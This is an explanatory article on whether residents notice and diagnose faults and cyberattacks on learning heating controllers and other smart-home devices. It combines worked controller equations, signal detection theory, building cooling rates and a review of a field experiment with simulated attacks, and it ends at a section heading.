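# Human oversight of smart-home controllers: do users notice faults and attacks?

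## What an automated heating controller does and what its user can see and change

A smart-home controller is software that determines when and how much to heat or cool a home, and when to switch devices on or off. It controls heating through a thermostat that switches the boiler, or through motorised valves on the radiators. A plain thermostat holds one temperature, and a programmable one follows a weekly timetable that someone has entered. A learning controller adjusts the temperature itself, based on the resident's past choices, signs that people are at home, or the price of energy.

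Automated heating controllers usually give residents some way to monitor them and intervene. A resident who does so is performing, on a small scale, what regulators call human oversight. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines this as a person's active involvement in monitoring an automated system, evaluating its decisions and intervening where necessary. It also warns that adding a human to the process does not by itself improve outcomes. In a home, the question is whether residents notice when a breakdown or tampering disrupts the heating, find the cause and do something that helps.

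### From sensor to valve

Manufacturers keep their learning methods secret, so the clearest account of the loop comes from research. The worked example here is Squid, a heating controller that McAreavey, Liu and colleagues built for a trial in ten homes. They published its equations in *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* (2024).

A sensor in the radiator valve measures the temperature, and the controller's server collects the reading every few minutes. The server keeps separate learned preferences for each of five profiles (nights, mornings, weekdays, evenings and weekends) and checks the weekly timetable to see which profile applies. It then looks up the current energy price, which the design assumes changes every 30 minutes, and uses the profile and price to work out the target temperature. The valve's own electronics compare the target with the measured temperature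 and let hot water through or shut it off.

The controller does not use the sensor reading to choose the target. A faulty sensor therefore leaves the target correct but makes the controller supply the wrong amount of heat. If a preference is corrupted, the controller chooses the wrong target even when all the hardware works.

A learned preference in this system is just two numbers: the temperature the resident would want if energy were free, and the number of degrees they will give up for each extra penny per kilowatt-hour. A new profile starts at 22 °C and 0.245, so that

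target = 22 − 0.245 × price.

At 10 pence this gives 19.55 °C, which the controller rounds to 19.5 because the valve accepts only half-degrees. At 35 pence, the tariff's ceiling, it gives 13.5 °C, so a controller that is working correctly with fresh settings can leave a living room cold.

Now the resident feels chilly when the price is 10 pence and moves the slider to 22 °C. This is an override, a user's change to what the controller has decided. The valve works to 22 °C for one hour, and then the automation resumes. The controller also stores the pair "10 pence, 22 °C" and moves its estimate of the resident's preferred temperature at that price part of the way towards 22 °C. It uses Bayesian linear regression, in which one override closes a fraction v / (v + n) of the gap, where v is the variance of the model's estimate at that price (its uncertainty) and n is the variance that the designers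 assumed for random variation in people's choices. With the starting values, v is 1.4 and n is about 3.0, so the override closes roughly a third of the gap, and the next target at 10 pence is 20.5 °C instead of 19.5 °C.

The immediate hour of warmth addresses a frustration that McAreavey and colleagues report among users of an earlier design, in which a change only trained the model and did not affect the heating at that moment. Google says that turning the ring on its Nest thermostat similarly changes the temperature and helps to set the schedule for the following days.

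### What the resident can see and do

In McAreavey and colleagues' system, a side panel shows the current temperature, the target, the price, the active profile and whether the valve is open. The schedule page shows the targets the controller expects to set, up to a week ahead. A log lists past inputs and decisions, with a date, a time and a sentence for each event. It includes the resident's changes as well as the controller's.

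Besides overriding the target, the resident can edit the timetable or switch to manual mode. Manual mode turns off the automation, and in this system it lets the resident hold the valve open or shut for an hour at a time. Finally, the resident can reset a profile, which erases its learned preference and restores the starting values. Commercial products have rough equivalents. For example, Nest owners can turn off the learning and run a fixed schedule, as Google's *How manually changing the Nest thermostat schedule affects Auto-Schedule* explains.

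The heating does not need the resident's consent to run. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, separate two roles that people often treat as one, based on what happens if the person does nothing. Someone is in the loop if the system cannot produce a decision without them, a role Baum and Laux compare to a gate. Someone on the loop is more like a switch, because the system runs by default and the person can stop it or change its course.

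One device can offer both roles. According to Google's *Use Smart Schedule on your Nest Learning Thermostat (4th gen)*, the thermostat applies its schedule changes by itself on the "Automatic" setting and asks for approval on "Suggestions". Even on "Suggestions", the resident approves changes to the schedule, and the thermostat then follows that schedule without asking. A controller that picks a new target every half-hour would need 48 approvals a day if the resident had to approve each one, so the resident is usually on the loop. Even where approval is required, it provides no oversight if people give it routinely, as Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) point out in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*.

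Baum and Laux distinguish people who can intervene before a decision takes effect from people who review it later and can change only what comes next. A resident who opens the schedule at lunchtime, sees 13.5 °C planned for the evening and raises it is in the first group, while one who reads yesterday's log is in the second. I suspect neither is typical, though that claim needs data. A cold room is a common enough reason to check the controller, and by then the decision has already taken effect.

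"Oversight" may be the wrong word for what residents do with a heating controller. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for high-risk uses of AI, treats oversight as a deliberate activity for which an organisation designates and trains particular people. Nobody appoints or trains residents, who live with the system and may or may not look at it.

### Faults and attacks

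A fault is a failure or wrong setting that nobody intended, such as a sticking valve, a sensor behind a thick curtain, or a timetable with the wrong evening hours. An attack is deliberate, but the resulting cold may feel the same.

*Doing cybersecurity at home* (Vasalou, Benton and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of attack on a heating system. An integrity attack changes data, the model or commands so that the controller behaves wrongly. An availability attack makes the service inaccessible, which looks to the user like ordinary downtime. A privacy attack takes information; for example, a burglar could read heating records to learn when a house is empty, without changing anything.

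Integrity attacks on a learning controller come in two forms, and the equation above shows how they differ. In a poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts what the controller has learned. If an intruder gets into the household's account one evening, while the price is 10 pence, and enters 7.5 °C ten times, the evening target at that price falls from 19.5 °C to about 9.5 °C, using the published starting values. The evenings will stay cold until somebody repairs the profile, even if the intruder never logs in again. The morning profile is separate and does not change.

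In an evasion attack, the attacker feeds false input to an intact model. Suppose the true price is 10 pence but the controller receives 30. It sets a target of 14.5 °C, which is correct for the price it received. When it receives the true price again, the target returns to 19.5 °C. A user can't detect the attack from the 14.5 °C target alone, because the controller would set the same target on an evening when the price really was 30 pence.

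### Noticing, diagnosis and correction

Vasalou and colleagues designed their system to help users notice, diagnose and act on an attack. Noticing means seeing that something is wrong, diagnosis means finding the cause, and correction means taking the action that fixes it. Software designers make a similar division. *Diagnosing Unknown Attacks in Smart Homes* describes an automated technique that uses one method to detect unusual behaviour and a separate one to identify the class of attack by reasoning back from effects to possible causes, so that somebody can choose a suitable defence.

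Monitoring and intervention can fail for different reasons. According to Gaube and colleagues, monitoring succeeds only if the relevant information is available and the person detects it and interprets it correctly. Intervention requires, among other things, that the person is able to act and that a workable action exists. A resident might read the log, notice strange entries and still not know that a reset would help.

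The right action depends on the cause. A stuck valve needs to be repaired. Poisoning calls for a reset, though McAreavey and colleagues note that a reset during a continuing attack only exposes the fresh profile to the same false entries. A reset also erases what the controller learned from genuine entries. It does not help against evasion, which leaves the model undamaged, so the remedy in that case is to switch to manual mode and contact the provider.

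An override on its own is therefore not evidence of any of the three steps. People turn the heating up because they are ill, have guests or have been sitting still, and someone who overrides during an attack may be responding to the cold without suspecting the controller. The absence of an override also does not show that a resident missed the fault, because someone who notices it may put on a jumper instead. *Heating in human-HVAC interaction for smart homes* (Korus-Du, Stevens and colleagues, 2026), a review of 541 studies, describes residents managing warmth with clothing, windows and different rooms as well as with settings.

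An override also does not necessarily correct what the controller has learned. In the example of the poisoned evening profile, the resident comes home to a cold room and sets 20 °C. The room heats for an hour, then the override expires and the target drops to 10.5 °C. If the resident does this ten times, always at a price of 10 pence, the learned target rises only to about 14.3 °C, because the controller is now learning from ten genuine entries and ten false ones.

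Overriding the controller is a sensible response to a cold room, but during the evasion attack it can leave the controller's model wrong after the attack ends. If the controller records the resident's 20 °C setting with the false price of 30 pence, it will lower its estimate of how much the resident cares about cost. When the true price of 10 pence returns, it will set the target to 21 °C instead of 19.5 °C.

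### Hits, misses and false alarms

According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), being on the loop is difficult because the monitor needs a signal that separates a bad action from an unusual one. Signal detection theory is a standard way for psychologists to measure how well people make such distinctions when the evidence is uncertain. Gaube and colleagues apply it to the monitoring of AI systems, as does *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024). Applied to a home controller, the theory gives four possible outcomes.

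| | User reports a problem | User reports nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Fault or attack present** | Hit | Miss |
| **Controller working normally** | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The hit rate is the share of real faults and attacks that the user reports, and the false-alarm rate is the share of normal periods in which the user reports a fault or attack. Both rates depend on the user's sensitivity and response bias, so both are needed to tell the two apart. Sensitivity is how well a person distinguishes real faults or attacks from ordinary behaviour. Response bias is how ready they are to call something a fault or attack, whatever their sensitivity.

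The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A d′ of zero means the person is guessing. Response bias is c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)], which is negative for people who report readily and positive for those who are reluctant to.

Suppose one resident reports a problem on 80% of faulty evenings and 40% of normal ones, while another does so on 50% and 14%. They are about equally good at telling faulty evenings from normal ones (d′ is about 1.1 for both), but the first is more inclined to report a problem (c is −0.3, compared with +0.5 for the second). Warning people that attacks are coming could make the second resident as ready to report problems as the first without improving their ability to tell an attack from a price rise, so a hit rate among warned participants means little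 without their false-alarm rate.

False alarms matter even more when faults are rare. If 10 evenings in 1,000 are faulty, the first resident reports 8 of them and raises 396 false alarms. The second reports 5 and raises about 139 false alarms.

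## Which faults and attacks leave a sign in the home

How well residents can tell a fault or attack from normal operation depends first on whether it changes something they can feel, hear or read. It might change the room temperature, the sound of the equipment, the energy bill or the log.

### How fast a home cools

A home whose heating stops cools towards the outdoor temperature, faster at first and then more slowly. A common approximation is

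T(t) = T_out + (T_0 − T_out) e^(−t/τ)

where T_out is the outdoor temperature, T_0 is the indoor temperature when the heating stopped, and t is the time since then. The time constant τ is the heat the building stores per degree, divided by the rate at which it loses heat per degree of difference from outdoors. Heavy, well-insulated homes have a large τ. Halloran, Lizana and McCulloch (2024), in *Quantifying national space heating flexibility potential at high spatial resolution*, used the formula to estimate how long British homes stay comfortable without heating.

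Suppose it is 5 °C outside, the room is at 20 °C and the heating fails completely for five hours. With τ = 50 hours, e^(−5/50) is 0.905, so the room falls to 5 + 15 × 0.905 = 18.6 °C. With τ = 15 hours, the factor is 0.717 and the room falls to 15.7 °C. If the heating instead runs at half the necessary output, the temperature falls half as much, to 19.3 °C and 17.9 °C respectively.

The average British home seems to lie between these two. According to tado°'s *UK homes losing heat up to three times faster than European neighbours* (2020), the average UK home cools from 20 °C to 17 °C in five hours when it is 0 °C outside. That is 0.6 °C an hour and implies a τ of about 31 hours. The company sells heating controls and gives little detail about its method, but Halloran and colleagues reach a similar rate from national gas data. On a day colder than about four in five winter days, they find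 that the median gas-heated home takes 5.9 hours to fall from 21 °C to 18 °C, or about 0.5 °C an hour.

Any single value of τ is approximate, even for one house. Air cools faster than walls, so the temperature in a real room tends to fall faster at first than the formula predicts. *Unmasking the Role of Remote Sensors in Comfort, Energy and Demand Response* (2024) also cites an analysis of thermostat data from 10,000 houses, which found that time constants differed notably between summer and winter.

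For most of an evening, the two attacks in the previous section affect the room in the same way as a total failure. The false price keeps the valve shut until the room has cooled to 14.5 °C. With 5 °C outside, that takes 21 hours in the well-insulated home and a little over six in the leaky one. The poisoned evening profile, with its target of about 9.5 °C, also keeps the valve shut. The cold may help a resident notice a problem, but for the first six hours it feels the same whether the cause is the false price, the poisoned profile or a valve that has stuck shut.

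### Whether people feel a slow fall

Standard 55, the comfort standard of the American heating and cooling engineers' society ASHRAE (2012), limits how much the temperature of an occupied space may drift. The table compares those limits with the temperature drift in the two homes, again with 5 °C outside and no heating.

| Time | Largest change the standard allows | Fall with τ = 50 h | Fall with τ = 15 h |
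|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.1 °C | 0.1 °C | 0.2 °C |
| 30 minutes | 1.7 °C | 0.1 °C | 0.5 °C |
| 1 hour | 2.2 °C | 0.3 °C | 1.0 °C |
| 2 hours | 2.8 °C | 0.6 °C | 1.9 °C |
| 4 hours | 3.3 °C | 1.2 °C | 3.5 °C |

If the heating fails completely on a cold evening, the well-insulated home stays far inside every limit, and the leaky one crosses only the last limit, after about three and three-quarter hours. The failure can therefore count as acceptable drift for most of the time before bed.

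These are limits on comfort, though, and a person may notice a change that does not bother them, or miss the change and still find the result chilly. Hensen (1990), in *Literature Review on Thermal Comfort in Transient Conditions*, concluded that people experience drifts slower than 0.5 °C an hour as if the temperature were steady, meaning that the drift itself does not alter which temperatures they find comfortable. The standard he quotes puts the winter comfort range for light activity at 20 to 24 °C, and 18.6 °C is below that range however slowly the room got there.

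A later experiment suggests that people do feel slow drifts if they last long enough. In *Thermal Comfort, Perceived Air Quality and Intensity of SBS Symptoms* (2007), 52 people sat in a climate chamber while the temperature changed at rates from 0.6 to 4.8 °C an hour. They perceived all the changes once the exposure exceeded four hours, by which time the slowest had moved the temperature by 2.4 °C. The average British home cools at about this slowest rate when the heating fails completely, so someone at home all evening might notice towards the end.

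Favero, Sartori and Carlucci (2021), in *Human thermal comfort under dynamic conditions*, found that people react to cooling sooner than ASHRAE's standard implies. Thirty-eight people did their own office work in a chamber that began at about 22 °C and then warmed or cooled. Nobody had told them the temperature would change. They could press a button when they felt uncomfortable enough to want to act, and they did so because of the temperature in 119 of 159 cooling runs and 104 of 155 heating runs. The change was still within the standard's limits for 83% of the cold complaints, compared with 30% of the warm ones.

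I would not read the 119 out of 159 as a detection rate for homes. The slowest cooling setting was 1.4 °C an hour, faster than even the leaky home cools. Participants had a button in front of them, answered regular questionnaires about the room, and could not change their clothes once a session had started. The study also had no sessions at a constant temperature, so it gives no false-alarm rate. The difference between cold and warm is more likely to carry over to homes. Favero and colleagues found that cold discomfort depended mainly on how far the temperature had fallen, and warm discomfort on the temperature reached.

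A resident who moves between rooms has a better chance of noticing a temperature fault. Battistel, Vilardi and colleagues (2023), in *An investigation on humans’ sensitivity to environmental temperature*, had 26 people walk between chambers kept within a degree of 24 °C and say whether each was warmer or colder than the last. They were right 75% of the time when the difference was 0.38 °C and 95% of the time when it was 0.92 °C. It should therefore be fairly easy to notice that one bedroom is colder than the landing, but residents can't make that comparison if the whole house cools together.

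People coming in from the street may not notice the problem at first. Battistel and colleagues describe earlier work in which the same temperature felt pleasant or unpleasant depending on whether it relieved the discomfort people already felt when they arrived. By that reasoning, a 16 °C hall could feel welcoming on a freezing night until people take off their coats.

Indoor temperature also varies when the heating works properly. Hensen cites measurements in which it changed by 0.5 to 3.9 °C over 24 hours at a constant thermostat setting, depending on the heating and its controls. The 1.4 °C fall in the well-insulated home is within that range, so a resident who treated every fall of that size as a fault would raise many false alarms.

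### How feedback control hides a fault

The calculations so far assume that the heating has stopped or cannot keep up. But the controller compensates for many faults by adding heat until the measured temperature reaches the target. A draught or a partly blocked radiator therefore makes the equipment run longer before it makes the room colder.

A backup heater can hide a heat pump fault by keeping the home warm. For example, a home might need 6 kW of heat to stay at 20 °C. A heat pump that delivers three units of heat per unit of electricity draws 2 kW to supply it. If a fault cuts the pump's output to 3 kW of heat at the same efficiency, the pump draws 1 kW, and an electric resistance heater uses 3 kW of electricity to supply the other 3 kW of heat. The room stays at 20 °C, but electricity use for heating doubles from 2 kW to 4 kW.

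That assumes the faulty pump is as efficient as a healthy one. If it still draws 2 kW while delivering half the heat, the heating draws 5 kW in total. If it fails altogether, the resistance heater draws 6 kW. The home stays at 20 °C in every case, so the resident feels no difference.

People can feel too little heat but not wasted energy, because they sense only the temperature around them, not how much electricity or gas went into producing it. The controller holds the temperature steady by varying the energy input, so residents feel a fault only when the equipment runs out of capacity. Without the backup heater, the same faulty pump would leave the home with half the heat it needs, and the room would drift down towards 12.5 °C.

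A controller can also waste energy by keeping a room too warm. Residents can feel this, but Favero and colleagues' results suggest that they tolerate it for longer than a room that is too cold. An attacker who wanted to waste a household's money could probably raise the target temperature by a degree or two with less risk of complaint than lowering it by the same amount.

With a faulty temperature sensor, the room changes while the readings stay the same. If the sensor reads 3 °C too high and the target is 20 °C, the controller stops heating when the room is at 17 °C. The display shows that the target has been reached, so the resident feels cold but finds no reason for it on the screen.

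### Sound and the energy bill

Residents can sometimes hear whether the heating is on, because boilers, pumps and motorised valves make noise. Silence on a cold evening may mean that something has failed, or that the controller has correctly lowered the target temperature because the energy price is high. Sound is a better guide to whether a machine is running than to how much heat it delivers, since a pump at half output may sound the same as usual. Resistance heaters have no moving parts to hear. A new rattle is a useful sign, but many faults and most attacks on software would not produce one.

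Wasted energy shows up on the energy bill, but the bill arrives late and combines many causes in one total. If the 6 kW home needed that much heat all month, a healthy pump would use 1,440 kWh over 30 days. A pump running at half output with its backup heater would use 2,880 kWh, twice as much, which few people would overlook. If the backup heater ran unnecessarily for five hours on one evening, it would add only 10 kWh, or 0.7%, which nobody could pick out of a monthly total.

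Small, lasting errors are hard to notice for a different reason: cold weather can raise energy use by much more than they do, so a higher bill in January is weak evidence of a fault. According to tado°'s *The Cost of Comfort*, setting the thermostat 1 °C higher raises heating use by about 7%. The cooling model gives a similar figure. With 5 °C outside, going from 20 °C to 21 °C increases the difference from outdoors from 15 to 16 degrees, which raises heat loss by 6.7%. But if the outdoor temperature drops from 5 °C to 0 °C, a home kept at 20 °C needs a third more heat. Heat pumps also become less efficient in the cold. Halloran and colleagues illustrate cold weather with a figure of 2.5 units of heat per unit of electricity. Together, the two effects raise the healthy pump's draw from 2 kW to 3.2 kW.

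A resident could correct for the weather by dividing heating consumption by degree days, as Halloran and colleagues do to estimate heat loss. Degree days add up how far each day's mean outdoor temperature falls below 15.5 °C. A home that uses 900 kWh for heating over 300 degree days and 1,200 kWh over 400 has used 3 kWh per degree day both times, although the second bill is a third higher. If the figure jumps to 6, something other than the weather has probably changed. The resident needs a meter reading that separates heating from other uses, and must be willing to do the calculation.

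Even then the resident would not know the cause, because guests, open windows and a new baby also raise consumption. Automated detection has the same difficulty. *Beyond Control* (2019) proposes using smart thermostats to detect refrigerant leaks in cooling equipment, but its method needs a more complex thermal model for flats than for commercial cold rooms, because flats have poorer insulation and their occupants account for much of the cooling demand.

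When an attack makes the home colder, the energy bill goes down. This is a change in consumption, but it is unlikely to make people look for an intruder.

### When the log is wrong too

A log can reveal what the other signs can't. In the earlier example of poisoning through the household's account, the log would contain ten entries of 7.5 °C that the resident did not make. A resident who lives alone can check the entries against memory, which is independent of the controller, but in a shared home a housemate could have made them.

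The false-price attack leaves an accurate but misleading log, because the recorded target is correct for the recorded price. To find the error, the resident would have to check the price elsewhere, such as on the supplier's website.

An attacker who controls the software that writes the log can falsify or remove entries, and one of the household experiments tested an attack that deleted them. Suppose, as before, that one evening in a hundred is faulty. Suppose also that the log looks normal on 95% of healthy evenings and 20% of faulty ones. A normal-looking log then reduces the chance that tonight is faulty from 1% to about 0.2%. But if the attacker makes the log look normal on every evening of an attack, the chance of an attack stays at about 1%, and the resident learns almost nothing from reading the log.

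A log can be poor evidence even when nobody has tampered with it. *An IoT-Enabled Smart Home Automation System for Energy Efficiency with Web-Based Control* (Ahmed, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes a breadboard prototype that controls fans and lights in two model rooms. Every 30 seconds it logs energy use, which it estimates from its own commands and the rated power of each device. If it orders a 50 W fan to run at full speed and the fan has come unplugged, the log will still record 50 W. Ahmed and colleagues confirmed that the log matched the dashboard, but the same software produces both, so both could be wrong. They also report that the log files are not protected against editing, so someone could alter them to hide malicious activity. A commercial product may do better, but any system that records what it ordered instead of what happened has the same general problem.

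An independent instrument has its own sensor and does not get its reading from the controller. A cheap room thermometer qualifies, and so does the electricity supplier's meter. A second phone app that displays the controller's data does not. Which one helps depends on the problem:

| Problem | Effect on the room | What the log shows | What could reveal the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat pump at half output, with backup heater | None | Target reached | Electricity meter |
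| Sensor reads 3 °C too high | 3 °C too cold | Target reached | Separate thermometer |
| False price sent to the controller | Cools towards 14.5 °C | Correct target for the false price | Supplier's published price |
| False overrides entered through the account | Cools towards 9.5 °C | Overrides nobody in the home made | Residents' memory |
| Attacker controls the software and the log | Whatever the attacker chooses | Whatever the attacker chooses | Thermometer or meter, depending on the effect |

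Even an accurate thermometer can mislead, because temperature varies within a room. ASHRAE's standard allows a difference of up to 3 °C between ankle and head height, so a radiator valve near the floor and a thermometer on a bookshelf may show temperatures a degree or two apart when nothing is wrong. A change in that gap is the sign to look for, but a resident can recognise it only if they know what the gap used to be.

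A sign of a fault or attack also helps only if someone looks at it. Korus-Du and colleagues report that the difficulties of living with highly automated heating may lead residents to stop monitoring it over time, and people who monitor other automated systems often miss rare events. A resident who checks a thermometer on the shelf could discover a false log on the first evening of an attack, but it is also possible that nobody reads the thermometer all winter.

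## A field experiment in which households were not warned of attacks

A study of whether people notice attacks has to hide its purpose, because anyone who expects an attack will look for one. For *User experiences with simulated cyber-physical attacks on smart home IoT*, Huijts, Haans and colleagues (2023) studied 31 residents of nine Dutch and seven British households between September and December 2018. They told the residents, truthfully, that they wanted to learn how people live with smart devices, but not that they also planned to attack the devices and see whether anyone noticed.

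None of the devices controlled heating, but the experiment is still relevant because residents who find a lamp on or a room cold have to work out whether the cause is a malfunction, another person in the house or an intruder.

### Devices and attacks

Every household received weighing scales that store readings online, a security camera with a motorised shutter, a lamp, a voice-controlled speaker, and a smart socket with a digital photo frame plugged into it. The researchers installed the devices and let people use them as they liked for five weeks on average. Over roughly the next three weeks, they attacked the devices remotely using the login details, as an intruder with a stolen password could. They then interviewed the residents and told them that attacks had taken place, but not what they were. They repeated the attacks over about 12 days, this time asking people to report anything the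 researchers might have caused.

The attacks came in two or three strengths, depending on the device:

| Device | Weakest | Stronger | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Shutter closes and reopens once | Three times | Four times, a pause, then twice more |
| Scales | Latest weight disappears | Latest weight rises by 3.1 kg | A false weight appears, 8.9 kg above the latest |
| Lamp | Switches on or off once | Three times | Four times, a pause, then twice more |
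| Socket and photo frame | Switches on or off once | Three times | Four times, a pause, then twice more |
| Speaker | Says the radio is unavailable, and stops it if it is playing | Halves the radio's volume, or starts the radio quietly if it is off | (none) |

The pattern of four and two was Morse code. No participant recognised it.

Most of these attacks ended within a few minutes, although some left a lamp or photo frame on. The false weights had a longer effect because the scales identify people by weight, so a high reading in the main user's history stopped the scales from recognising that person. This lasting error resembles the effect of a poisoning attack on a heating controller.

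### What people noticed

Residents missed many of the unannounced attacks. When the researchers revealed them, some residents could not think of anything that might have been an attack. Others remembered something odd only then. One man had switched off the photo frame, gone out and come home to find it on. He briefly thought this was strange, then dismissed it.

People worried about the camera more than about any other device, yet almost nobody noticed its shutter move. One man said it would be "really creepy" if the shutter suddenly opened, and his partner said they had not seen that happen. Some households had pointed the camera at a wall or a balcony, where they could not see the shutter. Others could not remember whether they had left the camera on, or did not know whether a housemate had changed it. Two men thought the television had drowned out the sound or distracted them in the second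 round, when they knew attacks were coming, and one of them was sure he had been in the room.

Budimir, Fontaine and colleagues (2024) found a similar contrast in *We Are Not Equipped to Identify the First Signs of Cyber–Physical Attacks*. When they asked 544 British adults to imagine one attack each, attacks on the camera provoked the strongest emotions. They also analysed questionnaires in which residents of the 16 households described good and bad experiences with the devices. During the unannounced attacks, only 8 of the reports they analysed were about the camera, compared with 40 about the speaker.

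Of the 144 reports from that period, 7 concerned an attack and the rest described other problems. The researchers selected reports for analysis by looking for events that matched an attack and otherwise taking each person's most intense bad experience of the week. This should, if anything, have favoured attacks. The 7 reports still don't give a detection rate, because the analysis may have left out other attacks that residents noticed.

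Some attacks gave residents little or nothing to notice. Residents might have been in another room or have stopped using the device. Those who used the scales without opening the app would not see that a weight had changed. In some homes, the residents' own automation hid the attack. Residents who had set the lamp to come on when they got home could not tell that it had already been on.

### How people explained what they noticed

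People who noticed something usually blamed the technology, themselves or someone they lived with. One woman found the speaker on and assumed her boyfriend had left it on. Another household thought the socket had lost its Wi-Fi connection. A man who found a lamp on thought he had either forgotten it or finally got his automation to work. When the researchers showed him the list of attacks, he realised the automation had never worked.

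Households found equally plausible explanations for the false weights. One couple remembered that the woman had weighed herself holding a painting to find out how heavy it was, and they thought the scales had recorded the result as her partner's. He also wondered whether he had weighed himself with his shoes on.

These explanations were reasonable, because even without an attack the speaker misheard commands, apps logged people out, and the scales sometimes reported errors. When interviewers asked whether people's opinions of the devices had changed during the unannounced attacks, nobody mentioned thinking less of a device because of something an attack had caused. Their complaints were about ordinary malfunctions, such as a speaker that repeatedly played the wrong song.

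Nobody concluded that a hacker was responsible, though residents in two households briefly considered an outsider. One woman wondered whether somebody was on their Wi-Fi, but she and her partner decided that a system error was more likely. In four other households, somebody suspected the researchers. The researchers had carried out the attacks, but in at least one case an ordinary malfunction had prompted the suspicion.

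Knowing about hacking did not seem to help participants recognize the attacks. One couple mentioned the possibility of being hacked in several interviews, and their son-in-law was apparently a champion hacker, but they never suspected an attack on their own devices. Many participants thought they were too unimportant to be a target or had nothing worth stealing. Several also seemed unaware that an intruder could open the camera's shutter, the feature that made them feel safe.

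### What changed after the disclosure

Once people knew about the attacks, they noticed more of them and often identified them correctly. One man who was already in bed when the speaker started playing the radio called it "super-obvious". In another home, the lights went out twice while a woman was in the kitchen, and her partner was at least 95% sure that the researchers had done it.

Participants also blamed the researchers for ordinary malfunctions. One woman's list of suspected attacks included a real one, in which the scales failed to recognise her, but also the speaker's failure to turn on the light, which no attack had caused. One man found that the tablet was offline. His phone, which used the household's own router, still worked, so he traced the problem to the separate router the researchers had installed and was fairly certain they had interfered with it. His test was a good one,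 but the attacks did not include disconnecting the router.

According to Budimir and colleagues, the share of questionnaire reports that concerned an attack also rose, from 5% in the first round to 22% in the second (16 of the 73 reports analysed). However, attacks also came more often in the second round. In the first, half the households had started late and skipped the weakest attacks, so the schedule averaged 11.5 attacks per household over 23 days. In the second, it was 14 attacks over about 12 days. The daily rate therefore rose from 0.5 to 1.2, which could by itself roughly double the number of attacks that people reported each day.

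The second round differed in other ways too. Residents had already been through most of the attacks once, and the researchers had asked them to look for more. In the final interview, the researchers also went through a list of the second-round attacks with dates and times, which may have helped residents remember them, but they did not do this for the first round. There was no comparison group that went through a second round without being told about the attacks, so it is impossible to say how much of the improvement came from knowing about them.

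### Response bias and sensitivity

Huijts and colleagues explain the results with signal detection theory. In the first round, they argue, people were reluctant to call anything an attack and also poor at telling attacks from malfunctions. The disclosure changed their response bias, making them readier to report attacks, but their sensitivity stayed low. (Huijts and colleagues call the greater readiness a "higher" response bias, whereas on the scale used earlier it is a lower value of c.)

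This is plausible, but the study can't confirm it. Suppose residents reported 10% of attacks and 2% of ordinary malfunctions as attacks before the disclosure, which gives a d′ of about 0.8. If they reported 40% of attacks and 15% of malfunctions as attacks afterwards, d′ would still be about 0.8, and only their readiness to report an attack would have changed. If they reported 40% of attacks but only 5% of malfunctions as attacks, d′ would be about 1.4, and they would have become better at telling the two apart.

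Either explanation would account for the increase in both correct reports and false alarms in the interviews. The researchers could not choose between them because they did not count how many malfunctions occurred or how many of those people took for attacks.

The disclosure may also have made people pay more attention. Someone who listens for the shutter has better evidence than someone absorbed in a television programme, so greater attention would raise sensitivity even if people had learned nothing about attacks. This improvement differs from learning to diagnose the cause of an event, and it might fade once people stopped expecting attacks.

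### Does a device acting on its own mean an attack?

Several participants suspected an attack if a device did something nobody had asked for, and assumed a glitch if it failed to do what they asked. One woman explained that everyone is used to technology failing, but a device switching itself on does not look like a technical fault.

This rule makes some sense. Suppose that in one month ordinary malfunctions cause 20 failures to respond and 2 unrequested actions, and an intruder causes one of each. One in three unrequested actions is then an attack, compared with one in 21 failures. An unrequested action is much better evidence of an intruder, but someone who suspects an attack only when they see one will still miss half the attacks.

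Huijts and colleagues call the rule incorrect because an intruder can also stop a device from working. Budimir and colleagues give the example of preventing a smart door from locking. Huijts and colleagues add that their experiment did not test the rule, since none of the attacks blocked a command. The rule seemed to work well for participants because nearly all the attacks they could see or hear were unrequested actions.

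The scales were arguably a partial test of the rule, which did not hold. After the false weights, the scales did not recognise the main user when they stepped on. To the user this looked like a device failing to do its job, and one woman took it that way, remarking that "these things can happen".

The rule would work even less well for a heating controller. A learning controller routinely makes changes that nobody requested, so a resident who treated each one as an attack would constantly raise false alarms. During the false-price attack, the resident would see only that the heating had failed to come on and, following the rule, would blame a glitch.

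Participants also used more specific signs. One noticed that the speaker had played a radio station through a service other than the household's default music app, which was good evidence because nobody at home normally used that service. Another reasoned that a device that goes on, off and on again is not doing so by accident, but Huijts and colleagues point out that technical errors can repeat too.

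### Can anyone rely on the resident?

Huijts and colleagues conclude that "one cannot rely much on a typical IoT user" to detect such attacks (IoT, the Internet of Things, means internet-connected devices). They recommend better information for users and automated intrusion detection.

Some features of the study probably made residents seem worse at noticing attacks than they are. The attacks were mild for ethical reasons, and Huijts and colleagues expect that louder or longer ones would attract more attention. Some attacks never ran because the devices had lost their connection to the service that carried them out. In the first round, the researchers did not establish whether residents were close enough to notice. Residents had also received several unfamiliar devices at once, and they trusted the researchers who had chosen and installed them. Someone who has owned one thermostat for years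 may have a better idea of how it normally behaves.

Other features of the experiment probably made attacks easier to notice. Participants kept diaries and regularly answered questions about the devices, which few people do at home. Most had agreed to spend a lot of time at home during the study. The rules excluded households with children or pets, so there were fewer innocent explanations for a lamp that came on by itself. Many real attacks also have no immediately noticeable effect, as Huijts and colleagues note.

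The experiment also barely tested whether residents could correct a problem they noticed. The researchers kept the passwords, so a resident who suspected an intruder could have unplugged the device but could not have locked the intruder out of the account.

The evidence that residents misdiagnosed attacks is stronger than the evidence that they failed to notice them. An attack may have gone unnoticed only because the room was empty, but a resident who blamed a painting for a false weight had noticed the problem and misidentified its cause. Budimir and colleagues go too far when they conclude that people are not emotionally equipped to identify small malfunctions. A lamp that switches itself on for 20 seconds does little harm, so we can't infer much from a weak reaction to it about how people would react to a cold house.

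Residents have much longer to notice a heating attack that lasts all evening than a moving shutter. The false weights are the nearest equivalent in this experiment, because they could affect every later weighing. People in at least three households noticed a problem with the scales, but they blamed shoes, the painting, a housemate or the scales themselves. A longer attack on the heating may likewise be easier to notice but no easier to diagnose. Vasalou and colleagues tested this more directly in their heating trial in winter 2023.

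## A field experiment with logs, manual mode and warned households

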